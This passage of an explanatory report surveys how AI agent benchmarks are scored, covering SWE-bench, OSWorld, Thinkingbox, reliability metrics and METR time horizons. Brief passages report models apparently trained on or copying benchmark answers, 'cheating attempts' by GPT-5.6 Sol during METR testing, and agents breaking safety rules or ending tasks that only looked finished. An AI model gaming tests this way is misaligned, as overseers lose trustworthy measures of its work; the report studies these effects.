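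IBM doubted the human figure and ran its own test. Saon, Kurata and colleagues (2017), in *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines*, had three transcribers listen to each recording several times, with a fourth checking their work. The best of them had an error rate of 5.1%, lower than IBM's 5.5% and Microsoft's 5.8%, so whether machines had caught up with people in 2016 depended on how carefully the people had worked. Five months later Microsoft also reached 5.1%, in Xiong, Wu and colleagues' *The Microsoft 2017 Conversational Speech Recognition System*.

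IBM also found that the result did not carry over to slightly different calls. CallHome, the other half of the test, consists of conversations between friends and relatives. The best transcriber had a word error rate of 6.8% on these calls, compared with 10.3% for IBM's system. One likely reason is that the system had been trained on recordings of 36 of the 40 Switchboard test speakers. The training data also consisted almost entirely of calls between strangers.

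As on ImageNet, some of the remaining errors came from flaws in the test. For *Toward Zero Oracle Word Error Rate on the Switchboard Benchmark* (Faria, Janin and colleagues, 2022), a linguist corrected the reference transcripts. Many of the problems came from a script that had changed every "I'm" to "I am", whatever the speaker said. With the corrected transcripts and fairer scoring, IBM's record error rate fell from 4.3% to 2.3%, so nearly half of the errors originally counted were not real mistakes by the system. Two paid transcription services had error rates of 4.3% and 4.8% under similar rules. This is a more convincing win for the machine than the one in 2016, although the IBM system had an advantage because its audio was already cut into utterances.

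### Agent benchmarks since 2023

Agents started from much lower scores. SWE-bench, the original set of software repair tasks, came out in October 2023, and the best model in its launch paper solved 1.96% of them. WebArena, which tests agents on working copies of websites such as a shop and a forum, came out in July 2023. OSWorld, a set of 369 tasks on an ordinary desktop computer, came out in April 2024.

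| Benchmark | Early score | Later scores | Human baseline | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, full set | 1.96% (Oct 2023) | 20% (Aug 2024) | none measured | harness |
| SWE-bench Verified | 33.2% (Aug 2024) | 74.9% (Aug 2025), 80.9% (Feb 2026), 92 to 94% (later in 2026) | none measured | new task set; harness varies |
| SWE-bench Pro, public set | 23.3% | 80.3% (eight months later, by July 2026) | none given | new task set; harnesses not named |
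| WebArena | 14.4% (July 2023) | 58.1% (Jan 2025) | 78.2% | harness |
| OSWorld | 12.2% (April 2024) | 83.5% (by June 2026, on OSWorld-Verified) | 72.4% | repaired task set; harness |
| OSWorld 2.0 | 20.6% (June 2026) | – | none given | new task set and scoring |

The 58.1% score on WebArena comes from OpenAI's Computer-Using Agent, which is much older than the current models, so it is a poor guide to what they could score. On OSWorld, the best agents now score above the human baseline, although people set that baseline on the original tasks and Claude Opus 4.8 scored its 83.5% on the repaired set.

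Some large jumps in the software repair rows did not come from better models. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that 93 developers reviewed 1,699 of the original tasks and OpenAI discarded 68.3% of them, mostly for vague instructions or unfair tests. GPT-4o scored 16% on the full original set and 33.2% on the 500 tasks in the new set. Part of the difference comes from the new set's larger share of easy repairs. But scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, which suggests that the discarded tasks had been lowering the agents' scores.

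The harness made an even bigger difference in those years. On SWE-bench Lite, an easier subset of the same tasks, GPT-4 scored 2.7% with an early harness that only looked up relevant files and 28.3% with a later one called CodeR. Some of the rise from 1.96% to 20% on the full set may therefore have come from better software around the models.

None of the SWE-bench versions in the table has a measured human success rate, so we can't tell whether an agent that scores 80% is better or worse than engineers at these repairs. OpenAI expected a typical engineer to score below 100%, but its reviewers estimated only how long each repair would take an engineer who could work out the solution. They estimated under 15 minutes for 196 of the 500 tasks in Verified and over an hour for 45.

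### Slow start, fast middle, slow end

Scores on a benchmark tend to rise slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again, partly because percentages stop at 0 and 100. Moving from 2% to 20%, from 23% to 80% or from 90% to 99% is roughly the same step in log-odds (about 1.1 in base 10), but the gains in percentage points are 18, 57 and 9. An agent that improved at a steady pace in log-odds would therefore seem to speed up in the middle and slow down near the top.

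The choice of tasks adds to this. Benchmark designers usually pick tasks that current agents fail, so the first scores are low. If many of the tasks are about equally hard, agents start passing most of them around the same time. The remaining tasks are unusually hard or broken.

SWE-bench Verified seemed to follow this course. The best score rose by more than 40 points in the benchmark's first year but by only six in the next six months, up to February 2026. OpenAI then stopped using the benchmark because it had faulty tests and models showed signs of having been trained on the answers, but scores kept rising. Claude Opus 5.5's results in Liu and Han's harness comparison work out to about 92 to 94% of all 500 tasks, which means the failure rate had more than halved again. To score that high, an agent must pass at least 40 of the roughly 82 tasks that OpenAI's reviewers considered seriously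 flawed. It is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from better engineering and how much from knowledge of the answers.

A benchmark is saturated when the best scores are so close to the top that it no longer distinguishes between systems. Researchers then build a harder one. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) describes AndroidWorld, a benchmark of phone tasks, as saturated for specialised agents on its simpler tasks. For desktop tasks, a harder replacement already exists.

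### Starting again at 20%

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026) came out in June with 108 new tasks. The median task takes a person about 1.6 hours, compared with about two minutes in the original OSWorld. One new task is an expense claim, much messier than the invented one at the start of this report. The agent has to follow a guide to an old claims website, find the right amounts among receipts, emails and bank records, and recover missing employee details from an earlier claim. While it works, a new email arrives that changes the task. The agent should also notice an inconsistency that only the user can clear up and ask about it before submitting.

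Claude Opus 4.8 had the best result, completing 20.6% of the tasks at about $72 per task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed 13.0% at about $25 per task. Similar agents score 79 to 83% on the older OSWorld. The scores are lower here because the new tasks are longer, involve more programs and often depend on facts that the instructions do not mention.

The scoring has also changed. Tasks in *OSWorld 2.0* average about 27 checkpoints, and the agent has to satisfy all of them for a task to count as complete. With partial credit, Opus 4.8 scored 54.8%. Its drop from the old benchmark to the new one is therefore 63 points if only completed tasks count, or 29 points with partial credit. Opus 4.8 completed 20.6% of tasks when it could send several actions at once and 18.5% when it sent them one at a time.

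*OSWorld 2.0* has no human success rate either. Two people completed each task during quality checks, so the tasks are possible, but we don't know how often an office worker would satisfy all 27 checkpoints on the first attempt.

Test conditions are starting to vary. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) runs the same 108 tasks with an agent that can type commands as well as click on the screen, whereas most of the official baselines mainly use the screen. It also replaces the AI model that plays the user and judges some of the results. A higher score from this set-up could reflect a real improvement for customers and still not be comparable with the 20.6%.

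### Why the scores do not form one line

If successive benchmarks were put on one chart, the jumps and falls between them would not reflect changes in the agents. For software repair, the success rate would climb from 2% to 20%, jump to 33% because OpenAI removed bad tasks, climb to 81%, fall to 23% with the switch to SWE-bench Pro, and climb back to 80%.

Shifting the newer scores up or down doesn't make them comparable with the older ones. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, scored 16% on the original SWE-bench and 33.2% on Verified, but this doesn't show what an agent with 80% on one would score on the other. The leading desktop agents were within about four points of each other on the old OSWorld, but on *OSWorld 2.0* the best completed more than 1.5 times as many tasks as GPT-5.5. Converting scores between two benchmarks would require running a wide range of agents on both under the same conditions.

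*Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, a Second Thoughts blog post about METR's research, points out that someone who looked at speech recognition scores in 2013 might have estimated the scores for 2015, but could not have guessed that reading comprehension would improve rapidly after 2016. By 2018 language models had passed the human baseline on one reading test but were still useless for most tasks. The benchmarks hard enough to challenge the models of a few years from now usually don't exist yet, so there are no earlier scores to extrapolate from. METR's time horizons are one attempt to address this problem, by placing tasks from different benchmarks on a common scale of human working time.

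### How fast failures halve

Within one benchmark, the time it takes for failures to halve is a useful summary of progress. On the public set of SWE-bench Pro, OpenAI reports a rise from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Failures therefore fell from 76.7% to 19.7%. If they fell by the same proportion every month, then

halving time = 8 × log 2 ÷ log (76.7 ÷ 19.7) ≈ 4.1 months

The same calculation gives very different results for other series:

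| Series | Errors or failures | Period | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, top-5, 2012 to 2017 | 16.4% to 2.25% | 5 years | 21 months |
| Switchboard, May 2015 to August 2017 | 8.0% to 5.1% | 27 months | 42 months |
| SWE-bench Verified, August 2024 to February 2026 | 66.8% to 19.1% | 18 months | 10 months |
| SWE-bench Pro, public set | 76.7% to 19.7% | 8 months | 4 months |

Agents' failure rates have been halving faster than the error rates of older systems did. But the data for the older systems starts at much lower error rates, where the remaining mistakes may be harder to remove. The rates also count different kinds of error, wrong words or labels for the older systems and failed repairs for the agents.

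Halving times for the failure rate measure progress poorly when success rates are low. On the original SWE-bench, the failure rate fell from 98% to 80% in ten months, which gives a halving time of almost three years, even though the number of solved tasks grew tenfold. In log-odds, that gain was about as large as the later rise on SWE-bench Pro.

The four-month figure for SWE-bench Pro comes from only two scores, and OpenAI names neither the models nor the harnesses behind them. It is also accurate only if the tasks are sound and the agents passed them legitimately. If 15% of the tasks are impossible, which is the low end of the estimate in *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, and every agent fails those tasks, progress looks slower than it is. The failure rate on the remaining tasks would have fallen from about 73% to under 6%, halving about every two months.

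Memorised answers have the opposite effect. The repairs come from public projects, and newer models may have seen more of the solutions in training. When OpenAI looked for memorisation in February 2026, it found fewer and milder cases on SWE-bench Pro than on Verified, and no model could recite a complete fix. Nobody has published what share of passes came from solutions that were memorised or copied during the test, so the amounts below are only illustrative.

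| Assumption about SWE-bench Pro | Halving time |
|---|---|
| the scores are right as reported | 4.1 months |
| 15% of tasks are impossible and always fail | 2.2 months |
| the last score includes 10 points from known or copied answers | 5.8 months |
| both of these | 3.9 months |
| the last score includes 9.5 points from a better harness | 5.7 months |

The 9.5 points in the last row are the gap between Claude Opus 4.5's scores on this benchmark with two different harnesses. For *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the non-profit Center for AI Safety (CAIS) guarded against such effects by first checking that its set-up could reproduce the scores OpenAI had reported for GPT-5.4. It also documented its hardware, which can affect results too.

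## Would the same agent succeed again?

Most published scores for agents come from a single attempt at each task. If the testers ran the same agent again, it would fail some tasks it had solved the first time and solve some it had failed. The overall score might barely move, because these changes partly cancel out. But they would matter to a company that wants its expense claims entered correctly every month.

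### Two sources of chance

Suppose an agent solves 60 of 200 tasks, a success rate of 30%. The standard error, which measures how far an estimate typically lies from the true value, is

standard error = √(0.3 × 0.7 ÷ 200) ≈ 3.2 percentage points

A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors in each direction, so the result is 30% plus or minus about 6 points. On another 200 similar tasks, the agent could easily score 25% or 35%.

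Part of this margin comes from the choice of tasks, and part from the agent, which may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. Repeating the test on the same tasks reduces only the agent's part. An agent that always solves the same 60 of the 200 tasks will score 30% on every repeat, but the repeats don't make its score on 200 new tasks any less uncertain.

Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, give a formula that keeps the two parts separate. For N attempts at each of M tasks,

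(standard error)² = (V + W ÷ N) ÷ M

V is the variance in the chance of success across tasks, so it is large when the agent nearly always succeeds at some tasks and nearly always fails at others. W is the variance of a single attempt, averaged across tasks. For a task with chance of success p, that variance is p(1 − p). More attempts per task shrink only W ÷ N, while more tasks shrink the whole result. With one attempt per task, the formula gives the same result as the simple one above.

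In their worked example, a simulated agent attempts each of 20 tasks 20 times and succeeds in 48.25% of the attempts. The correct standard error is 7.3 points, almost three times the 2.5 points obtained by treating the 400 attempts as 400 separate tasks. The tasks' chances of success were drawn evenly from 0 to 100%, so even unlimited attempts at 20 such tasks would leave a standard error of about 6.5 points.

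The formula assumes that the tasks are drawn at random from a larger population. But benchmark designers choose them deliberately, and repeating the tasks cannot correct for an unrepresentative selection.

### How much scores change between runs

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much results vary between runs on the 500 repairs in SWE-bench Verified. They combined three open models with two harnesses and two settings of temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into the model's choice of words. They ran each of the twelve combinations ten times, for a total of 60,000 attempts.

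When the same model was run repeatedly in the same harness, its highest and lowest scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the model and harness. The model DeepSWE-preview averaged 31.4% in one harness, but its individual runs ranged from 28.8% to 32.4%.

Qwen3-32B's score still ranged from 19.8% to 25.2% across runs at temperature zero, even though the model then always picks the likeliest next word. Servers process many requests together, which can cause tiny rounding differences that change which word is likeliest. Two attempts usually diverged within the first few per cent of their text, and the agent then read different files and tried different repairs. Temperature zero also lowered DeepSWE-preview's score by 11 points in one harness, so it's a poor way to make an agent dependable.

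For DeepSWE-preview's 31.4%, the simple formula gives a standard error of 2.1 points, while the ten scores had a standard deviation of 1.0 point. Most of the uncertainty about how it would do on other repairs therefore came from the choice of tasks. Someone comparing two agents on only these 500 repairs can ignore the uncertainty from task choice, but still needs to consider variation between runs.

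That variation is enough to produce many of the improvements developers report. With the study's typical standard deviation of 1.5 points per run, single runs of two identical agents would differ by more than 2 points about a third of the time. Testers would need about nine runs of each agent to detect a real difference of 2 points four times out of five.

These models were fairly weak, so the ranges may not apply to today's leading models. However, results also changed in Liu and Han's reruns, which included stronger models.

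Repeated runs can also show changes that an average hides. Milletarì and Kundu tested the open model Qwen3.8-27B on 104 banking support tasks before and after extra training, with 20 attempts at each task. Its average success rate rose from 47.9% to 62.4%. This gain of 14.5 points is much larger than its standard error of 1.2 points, which is about what variation between runs would produce by itself, so there is little doubt that the model improved on these tasks overall. But its observed success rate fell on 28 of them.

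### Two agents that both score 50%

An average success rate doesn't show whether an agent fails the same tasks every time. Two measures based on repeated attempts do. For a task with chance of success p, and k independent attempts,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

pass^k = pᵏ

Pass@k is the chance that an agent succeeds at a task at least once in k attempts, and pass^k is the chance that it succeeds in all k. A benchmark's score on either measure is the average over its tasks. Researchers were already using pass@k for code-writing models in 2021, while tau-bench introduced pass^k in 2024. Pass^k suits customer service, where many customers make the same request and each needs the right answer.

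Suppose one agent always solves the same half of the tasks and never solves the rest. Another solves every task half the time.

| | Always solves the same half | Solves every task half the time |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 50% | 50% |
| pass@3 | 50% | 87.5% |
| pass^3 | 50% | 12.5% |

The steady agent is easier to use without supervision if its user knows which half of the tasks it can do. The erratic agent is more useful to someone who can check the results easily, such as a programmer with a good set of tests, because three attempts will usually include a success.

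These are the two extremes for an agent with a pass@1 of 50%. Its pass^3 must be between 12.5% and 50%, and its pass@3 between 50% and 87.5%. Real agents fall between the extremes. In the experiments by Bjarnason and colleagues, Devstral-2 had a pass@1 of 63.5%, a pass@5 of 76.2% and a pass^5 of 49.1%. If every repair had been equally hard for it, its pass^5 would have been about 10%.

Testers never know p exactly, so they estimate both measures from n attempts at a task, of which c succeeded:

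pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

pass^k ≈ C(c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to pick b things out of a. Suppose an agent succeeds in three of five attempts. There are ten ways to pick two of the five. Both attempts succeed in three of these pairs and both fail in one, so the estimate of pass^2 is 30% and the estimate of pass@2 is 90%.

Milletarì and Kundu show that squaring the observed rate overestimates pass^2 on average, because it can count the same successful attempt twice. For an observed rate of 3/5, squaring gives (3/5)² = 36%.

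### Twenty attempts at each request

The largest gap between the two measures in recent results comes from Thinkingbox, a benchmark published in August 2026. It has 507 requests to the support desks of an invented shop, hotel chain, car insurer, bank and consulting firm. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 18 models that each attempted every request 20 times. The agent talks to a customer or employee played by a small AI model, looks up records, applies the company's policy and changes the database. A program compares the database with the correct end state, and 30 requests also have a rubric for the final reply.

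| Model | pass@1 | Solved at least once (pass@20) | Solved all 20 times | Solved only sometimes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 79.1% | 47.5% | 31.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 91.1% | 25.2% | 65.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 71.0% | 45.6% | 25.4% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 93.9% | 13.4% | 80.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 89.4% | 7.5% | 81.9% |

Li and colleagues report a pass^20 of 17.60% for Kimi-K3, higher than the 13.4% in the table. They used the shortcut, which counts a task solved in 19 of 20 runs as 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36, of a solved task. But the published 47.53% for Claude Opus 5 matches a plain count of tasks solved in all 20 runs (241 of 507), so the published figures seem to mix two methods. The table uses the plain count for every model.

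GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 resemble the steady and the erratic agent in the example. Their average success rates are within a point of each other, but Astra solved 231 tasks every time and Kimi-K3 only 68. Astra also failed more consistently, with 147 tasks it never solved, compared with 31 for Kimi-K3. Astra therefore failed all 20 attempts on at least 116 tasks that Kimi-K3 solved at least once. Those tasks are possible, and Astra probably kept making the same mistake.

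Claude Opus 5 succeeded on all 20 attempts at nearly twice as many tasks as GPT-5.4 did, although their average success rates are only 1.1 points apart. That difference is too small to show that either model is better on average, because each average has a standard error of between 1.6 and 2 points. The standard errors are this large because there are only 507 tasks, and repeating each one 20 times doesn't add new tasks.

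A high pass@20 helps a user only if something can tell the successes from the failures. Of 79,853 failed attempts that Li and colleagues examined, 67% looked finished. In those attempts, the agent had changed the database, closed the conversation without asking anything, and got no error from its last tool. A company without an answer key would have accepted many of them, so Kimi-K3's 93.9% is closer to an upper limit than to the success rate a company could offer its users.

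Requiring 20 successes is also a severe test, and the agent doesn't cause every failure. The simulated customers phrase their replies differently each time and occasionally make things up. Two AI judges flagged 6.3% of the customers' replies as unsupported or contradictory, although human reviewers confirmed only about half of a sample of these flags. Technical errors also count as failures. If outside faults spoiled 1% of attempts, a perfect agent would succeed in all 20 attempts on 82% of tasks.

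### Why an agent fails a task it can do

Randomness in the model and vague instructions can both cause an agent to fail a task it has solved before. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, tested both causes on the desktop tasks in OSWorld. An agent called Agent S3, running GPT-5, solved about 78% of the tasks at least once in ten attempts but only about 36% all ten times.

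Removing the randomness from three smaller models raised the share of tasks solved in all three attempts for two of them (from 12.5% to 18.0% and from 15.2% to 20.5%) but lowered it for the third (from 22.2% to 16.6%). Without randomness, a model can repeat the same choice on every attempt, whether that choice is good or bad.

Clearer instructions helped all three of the stronger models. The researchers rewrote each task to state what the grader would check, without revealing how to do the task.

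| Model | Three out of three, original instructions | Three out of three, clearer instructions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45.4% | 57.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.2% | 67.3% |
| Kimi 2.5 | 35.7% | 38.2% |

Some of the apparent unreliability therefore came from agents making different reasonable guesses each time about what the user wanted, where an office worker would ask. When the researchers let a simulated user explain what had gone wrong after a failed attempt, with up to five retries, the share rose to 70.6% for Claude and 63.4% for Kimi. Part of that gain came from having more tries. With retries but no explanation, the figures were 66.8% and 49.6%, so the explanation helped Kimi much more than Claude.

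Small cosmetic changes to the desktop also made Claude less consistent. It solved 61.2% of tasks in all three attempts when the desktop stayed the same, but only 55.7% when two of the three attempts took place on desktops with cosmetic differences.

### Right result, broken rule

An agent that succeeds every time can still be unsafe to use. ShellBench, the benchmark of everyday tasks mentioned earlier, scores safety requirements separately from task success. Each model attempts every task three times under identical conditions, with access to emails, calendars and receipts that include outdated information and phishing messages.

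GPT-6 Astra had the best score but passed all three runs in fewer than half of cases, according to UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts*, which relays a November 2026 TechCrunch report. Across all models, 15.7% of attempts broke at least one safety requirement, as did about 10% of the attempts that got the result broadly right.

The rate varied widely with the task. Agents forgot to allow for collecting a child from school in 79.5% of cases, recommended duplicate or wrong bill payments in 40.3%, and failed to hide a confidential bank token in 18.6%. Some of these are ordinary planning mistakes with serious consequences, so the 15.7% depends heavily on which requirements the designers wrote.

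### Twelve measures of reliability

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University (2026) tried to bring all these problems into one framework. They borrowed from aviation, nuclear power and car-making, where regulators ask how a system fails as well as how often. The framework divides reliability into four dimensions with twelve metrics, each scored from 0 to 1.

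| Dimension | Metric | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | outcome | average of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed on a task |
| Consistency | mix of actions | similarity of the types of action used in different runs |
| Consistency | order of actions | similarity of the sequence of actions in different runs |
| Consistency | resources | falls as cost, time and number of calls vary more between runs |
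| Robustness | faults | accuracy when tools fail at random, divided by normal accuracy |
| Robustness | environment | the same ratio when data formats or tool names change |
| Robustness | wording | the same ratio when the instructions are rephrased |
| Predictability | calibration | 1 minus the average gap between stated confidence and actual success rate |
| Predictability | discrimination | chance that a random success had higher stated confidence than a random failure |
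| Predictability | Brier score | 1 minus the average squared difference between confidence and result |
| Safety | compliance | share of tasks without a broken rule |
| Safety | harm | 1 minus the average severity of the violations that occur |

The expense task from the first section shows how they differ. If an agent enters the claims correctly in March but gets them wrong when given the same folder again, it has poor outcome consistency. If it fails because the ledger's columns are in a new order, it has poor environment robustness. If it gets the hotel limit wrong but reports low confidence, it is still fairly predictable, and the finance director can check that ledger first.

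Calibration is easy to confuse with discrimination, which is how well an agent's confidence separates its successes from its failures. An agent that succeeds 70% of the time and always reports 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for deciding which results to check.

The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability, using the Brier score for predictability. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out and report it separately because an average could obscure a rare disaster among many harmless runs.

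### Has reliability fallen behind accuracy?

The study's main claim is that two years of rapid gains in accuracy brought only small gains in reliability. It covers 15 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models, from GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku in early 2024 to GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash in 2026. The researchers ran each model five times on each task from two benchmarks. From GAIA, they used the 165 validation questions, which require browsing the web and working with files. From tau-bench, they used 26 of the 50 airline tasks because earlier work had found errors in the other 24.

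Overall reliability improved moderately on tau-bench and barely at all on GAIA. The parts moved very differently:

- Calibration improved noticeably, and the newest models broke far fewer rules.
- Outcome consistency stayed low, and smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so.
- Discrimination generally improved on tau-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models were worse than older ones.
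- Most models already coped well with tool faults and changed formats, but many still stumbled over rephrased instructions.

The overall score is flat partly because of how it is built. Two of the three robustness metrics were near their maximum for most models, so they had little room to rise. The score is also higher when an agent takes the same steps in the same order, which matters to an auditor but not to someone who only wants a correct ledger. With only 26 tasks, the standard error at an 80% success rate would be about 8 points, so small gains from one model to the next are hard to see.

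Outcome consistency also gives a perfect score to an agent that always fails. If a model improves from never solving a task to solving it 80% of the time, its outcome consistency on that task falls from 1 to 0.36, while its chance of five successes in a row rises from 0 to 33%. The researchers reasonably wanted a measure that doesn't simply repeat accuracy, but a model can become far more dependable for its users without scoring any better on this one.

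They also answer the objection that capable enough models will be reliable anyway. They agree that an agent with 100% accuracy is perfectly consistent, but current agents are far from that, and two agents with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways. Astra and Kimi-K3 are such a pair on Thinkingbox.

Thinkingbox also provides a partial check with newer models. Li and colleagues don't report outcome consistency, but it can be calculated from their figures as (2P − 1)² plus four times the variance in success rates across tasks, where P is pass@1.

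| Models, oldest to newest | pass@1 | Solved all 20 times | Outcome consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra | 46%, 65%, 62%, 58% | 9%, 25%, 16%, 46% | 0.53, 0.63, 0.62, 0.86 |
| Kimi-K2.6, Kimi-K3 | 38%, 57% | 3%, 13% | 0.47, 0.51 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, Qwen3.8-27B | 33%, 52% | 2%, 7% | 0.54, 0.50 |

The Kimi and Qwen models fit the Princeton claim, since their accuracy rose by 19 or 20 points while their outcome consistency hardly changed. Qwen's consistency fell slightly, although the number of tasks it solved every time rose from 12 to 38.

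OpenAI's models do not fit this pattern. Astra is much more consistent than its predecessors but has a lower average success rate than GPT-5.4. Claude Opus 5 is almost as consistent as Astra, at about 0.85. Neither model was in the Princeton study, so the claim may be right for the models it covered but already out of date for the newest ones. However, Thinkingbox is a single benchmark, and part of Astra's high consistency comes from the 147 tasks it failed every time. On ShellBench, where three successes are enough, Astra still fell short in more than half of cases.

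## How does success change as tasks get longer?

The expense task from the first section has 38 claims. Suppose an agent enters each claim correctly 98% of the time, and the ledger counts as done only if every claim is right. The chance of a correct ledger is then

0.98³⁸ ≈ 0.46

or 46%. For a whole quarter, with 114 claims, it drops to 10%. In general, if all n steps of a task must succeed, and each succeeds with chance p independently of the others, the whole task succeeds with chance pⁿ.

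Under this formula, small improvements add up just as small errors do. Sceptics often use it to argue that the errors put long tasks out of reach for AI agents.

### Small gains per step

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula around to ask how many steps H an agent can complete at a chosen success rate s:

H = ln(s) ÷ ln(p)

| Success per step | Longest task at 50% success | Longest task at 80% success | Success on a 100-step task |
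|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 6 steps | 2 steps | 0.003% |
| 95% | 13 steps | 4 steps | 0.6% |
| 99% | 68 steps | 22 steps | 37% |
| 99.5% | 138 steps | 44 steps | 61% |
| 99.9% | 692 steps | 223 steps | 90% |

Improving from 99% to 99.5% success per step doubles the length of task an agent can handle, because it halves the failures per step. The longer the task, the smaller the improvement needed to double its length. To finish two-step tasks half the time, an agent that finishes one-step tasks half the time has to improve from 50% to 71% per step. To go from 64 steps to 128 at the same success rate, it only has to improve from 98.9% to 99.5% per step. Someone who tested only single steps would therefore think progress had almost stopped, even while the feasible task length kept doubling.

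The formula assumes that p stays the same throughout the task and that the agent never repairs a mistake, but real agents can break both assumptions. An agent that adds up the ledger at the end may find and fix a mistake, so it will succeed more often than the formula predicts, while one whose work gets worse during the task will succeed less often.

### When a model sees its own mistakes

Sinha and colleagues used a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge to test whether p stays the same. They gave each model a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. In the main experiment, they used open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, and told them to answer without reasoning first.

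All but the two smallest models almost always got the first turn right. Within 15 turns, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of having made no mistakes. A model with a constant 99% accuracy per turn would have stayed above 50% for 68 turns. Larger models stayed above 50% for longer than smaller ones, even among those that almost always got the first turn right.

The models became less accurate as the task went on. This could have been because the conversation had grown long or because it now contained the model's own wrong answers. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones and varied the share of errors. Even with no errors in the history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone lowers accuracy somewhat. Accuracy fell further as they added more errors to the history, an effect they call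 self-conditioning. They think this happens because training teaches a model to continue a text in the most likely way, and a text full of errors is likely to continue with another error.

Bigger models were no less affected by earlier mistakes, but models that reason before answering were not affected. Reasoning also increased the number of steps a model could carry out in a single turn. DeepSeek-V3 failed at four steps without reasoning, while R1, its reasoning version, managed over 100. GPT-5 managed over 2,100, and the next best model, Claude 4 Sonnet, managed 432.

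Today's leading agents usually reason before they act, so self-conditioning may not be much of a problem for them. Adding up numbers is also very different from office work, where an early mistake may be a misunderstanding that affects everything afterwards.

### Measuring tasks in human time

Steps are a poor unit for comparing different kinds of work, because nobody can say how many steps fixing a bug takes. METR, the non-profit behind the maintainer study and the GPT-5.6 Sol test, instead measures a task's length by the time a skilled person needs to complete it. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reports that this measure strongly predicts whether a model will succeed. The paper suggests that agents often struggle more with stringing actions together than with the skills each action needs.

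The first version of the test had 170 tasks, mostly in software. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* breaks them down into 66 single-step tasks that take people up to 30 seconds, 97 tasks from the HCAST collection that take from about a minute to 30 hours, and seven AI research tasks that take at least eight hours.

METR first has people with the right expertise do the tasks. ErnestScribbler (2026) explains in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* that a task's length is the average time taken by the people who succeeded at it, and that METR estimates the length if nobody did. AI agents then attempt the same tasks, and METR records how often each agent succeeds at each one.

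For each agent, METR then fits a logistic curve to these results, with the logarithm of task length on the horizontal axis. In terms of log-odds, the curve is a straight line:

log-odds of success = β × log(h ÷ t)

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, and β sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The log-odds are zero when t equals h, so h is the agent's 50% time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. At 80% success the odds are 4 to 1, so the 80% horizon is h ÷ 4^(1/β).

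Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the original study, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. These two figures imply a β of about 1, so doubling the length of a task halves the odds of success. On the same curve, the model would succeed at about 20% of four-hour tasks.

A horizon of 12 hours means that a curve fitted to the agent's results on one set of tasks crosses 50% success at tasks that take a person 12 hours. It doesn't mean that the agent works for 12 hours, since it may finish much sooner than a person would. Nor does it mean that the agent can do everything a person can do in 12 hours, since it will fail some much shorter tasks and pass some longer ones.

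### The trend

The original study found that the 50% horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR (2026) revised the tasks in January and got the same long-run figure of 196 days when it combined the new results with the old ones for the earliest models. Recent growth has been faster. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists these 50% horizons:

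| Model | Release | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

The horizon doubled about every six months from GPT-4 to o1, and about every three and a half months from o1 to Opus 4.6. But the Opus 4.6 figure, the last in the table, is very uncertain. David Rein of METR called the measurement "extremely noisy", and its 95% confidence interval runs from 5 to 66 hours. If the true value were 5 hours, the doubling time since o1 would be almost five months, and if it were 66 hours, about two months.

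The interval is so wide because the test had few tasks left that the model couldn't do. To find the task length at which a model's success rate falls to 50%, METR needs tasks both shorter and longer than that, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest ones in the set. The estimate therefore depends on a handful of results on the longest tasks. For GPT-5.6 Sol, changing only how cheating attempts are counted moved the estimate from 11 hours to over 270.

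The measured horizon may also understate what agents can do on certain projects. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR researcher points out that agents working from very precise specifications have written a web browser and a C compiler, and moved a huge game to a new platform. Such work would take a person weeks or months. The results had flaws but were better than one would expect from the measured horizons. A detailed specification and a way to check each part probably make these projects easier than their length suggests.

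### The update of November 2026

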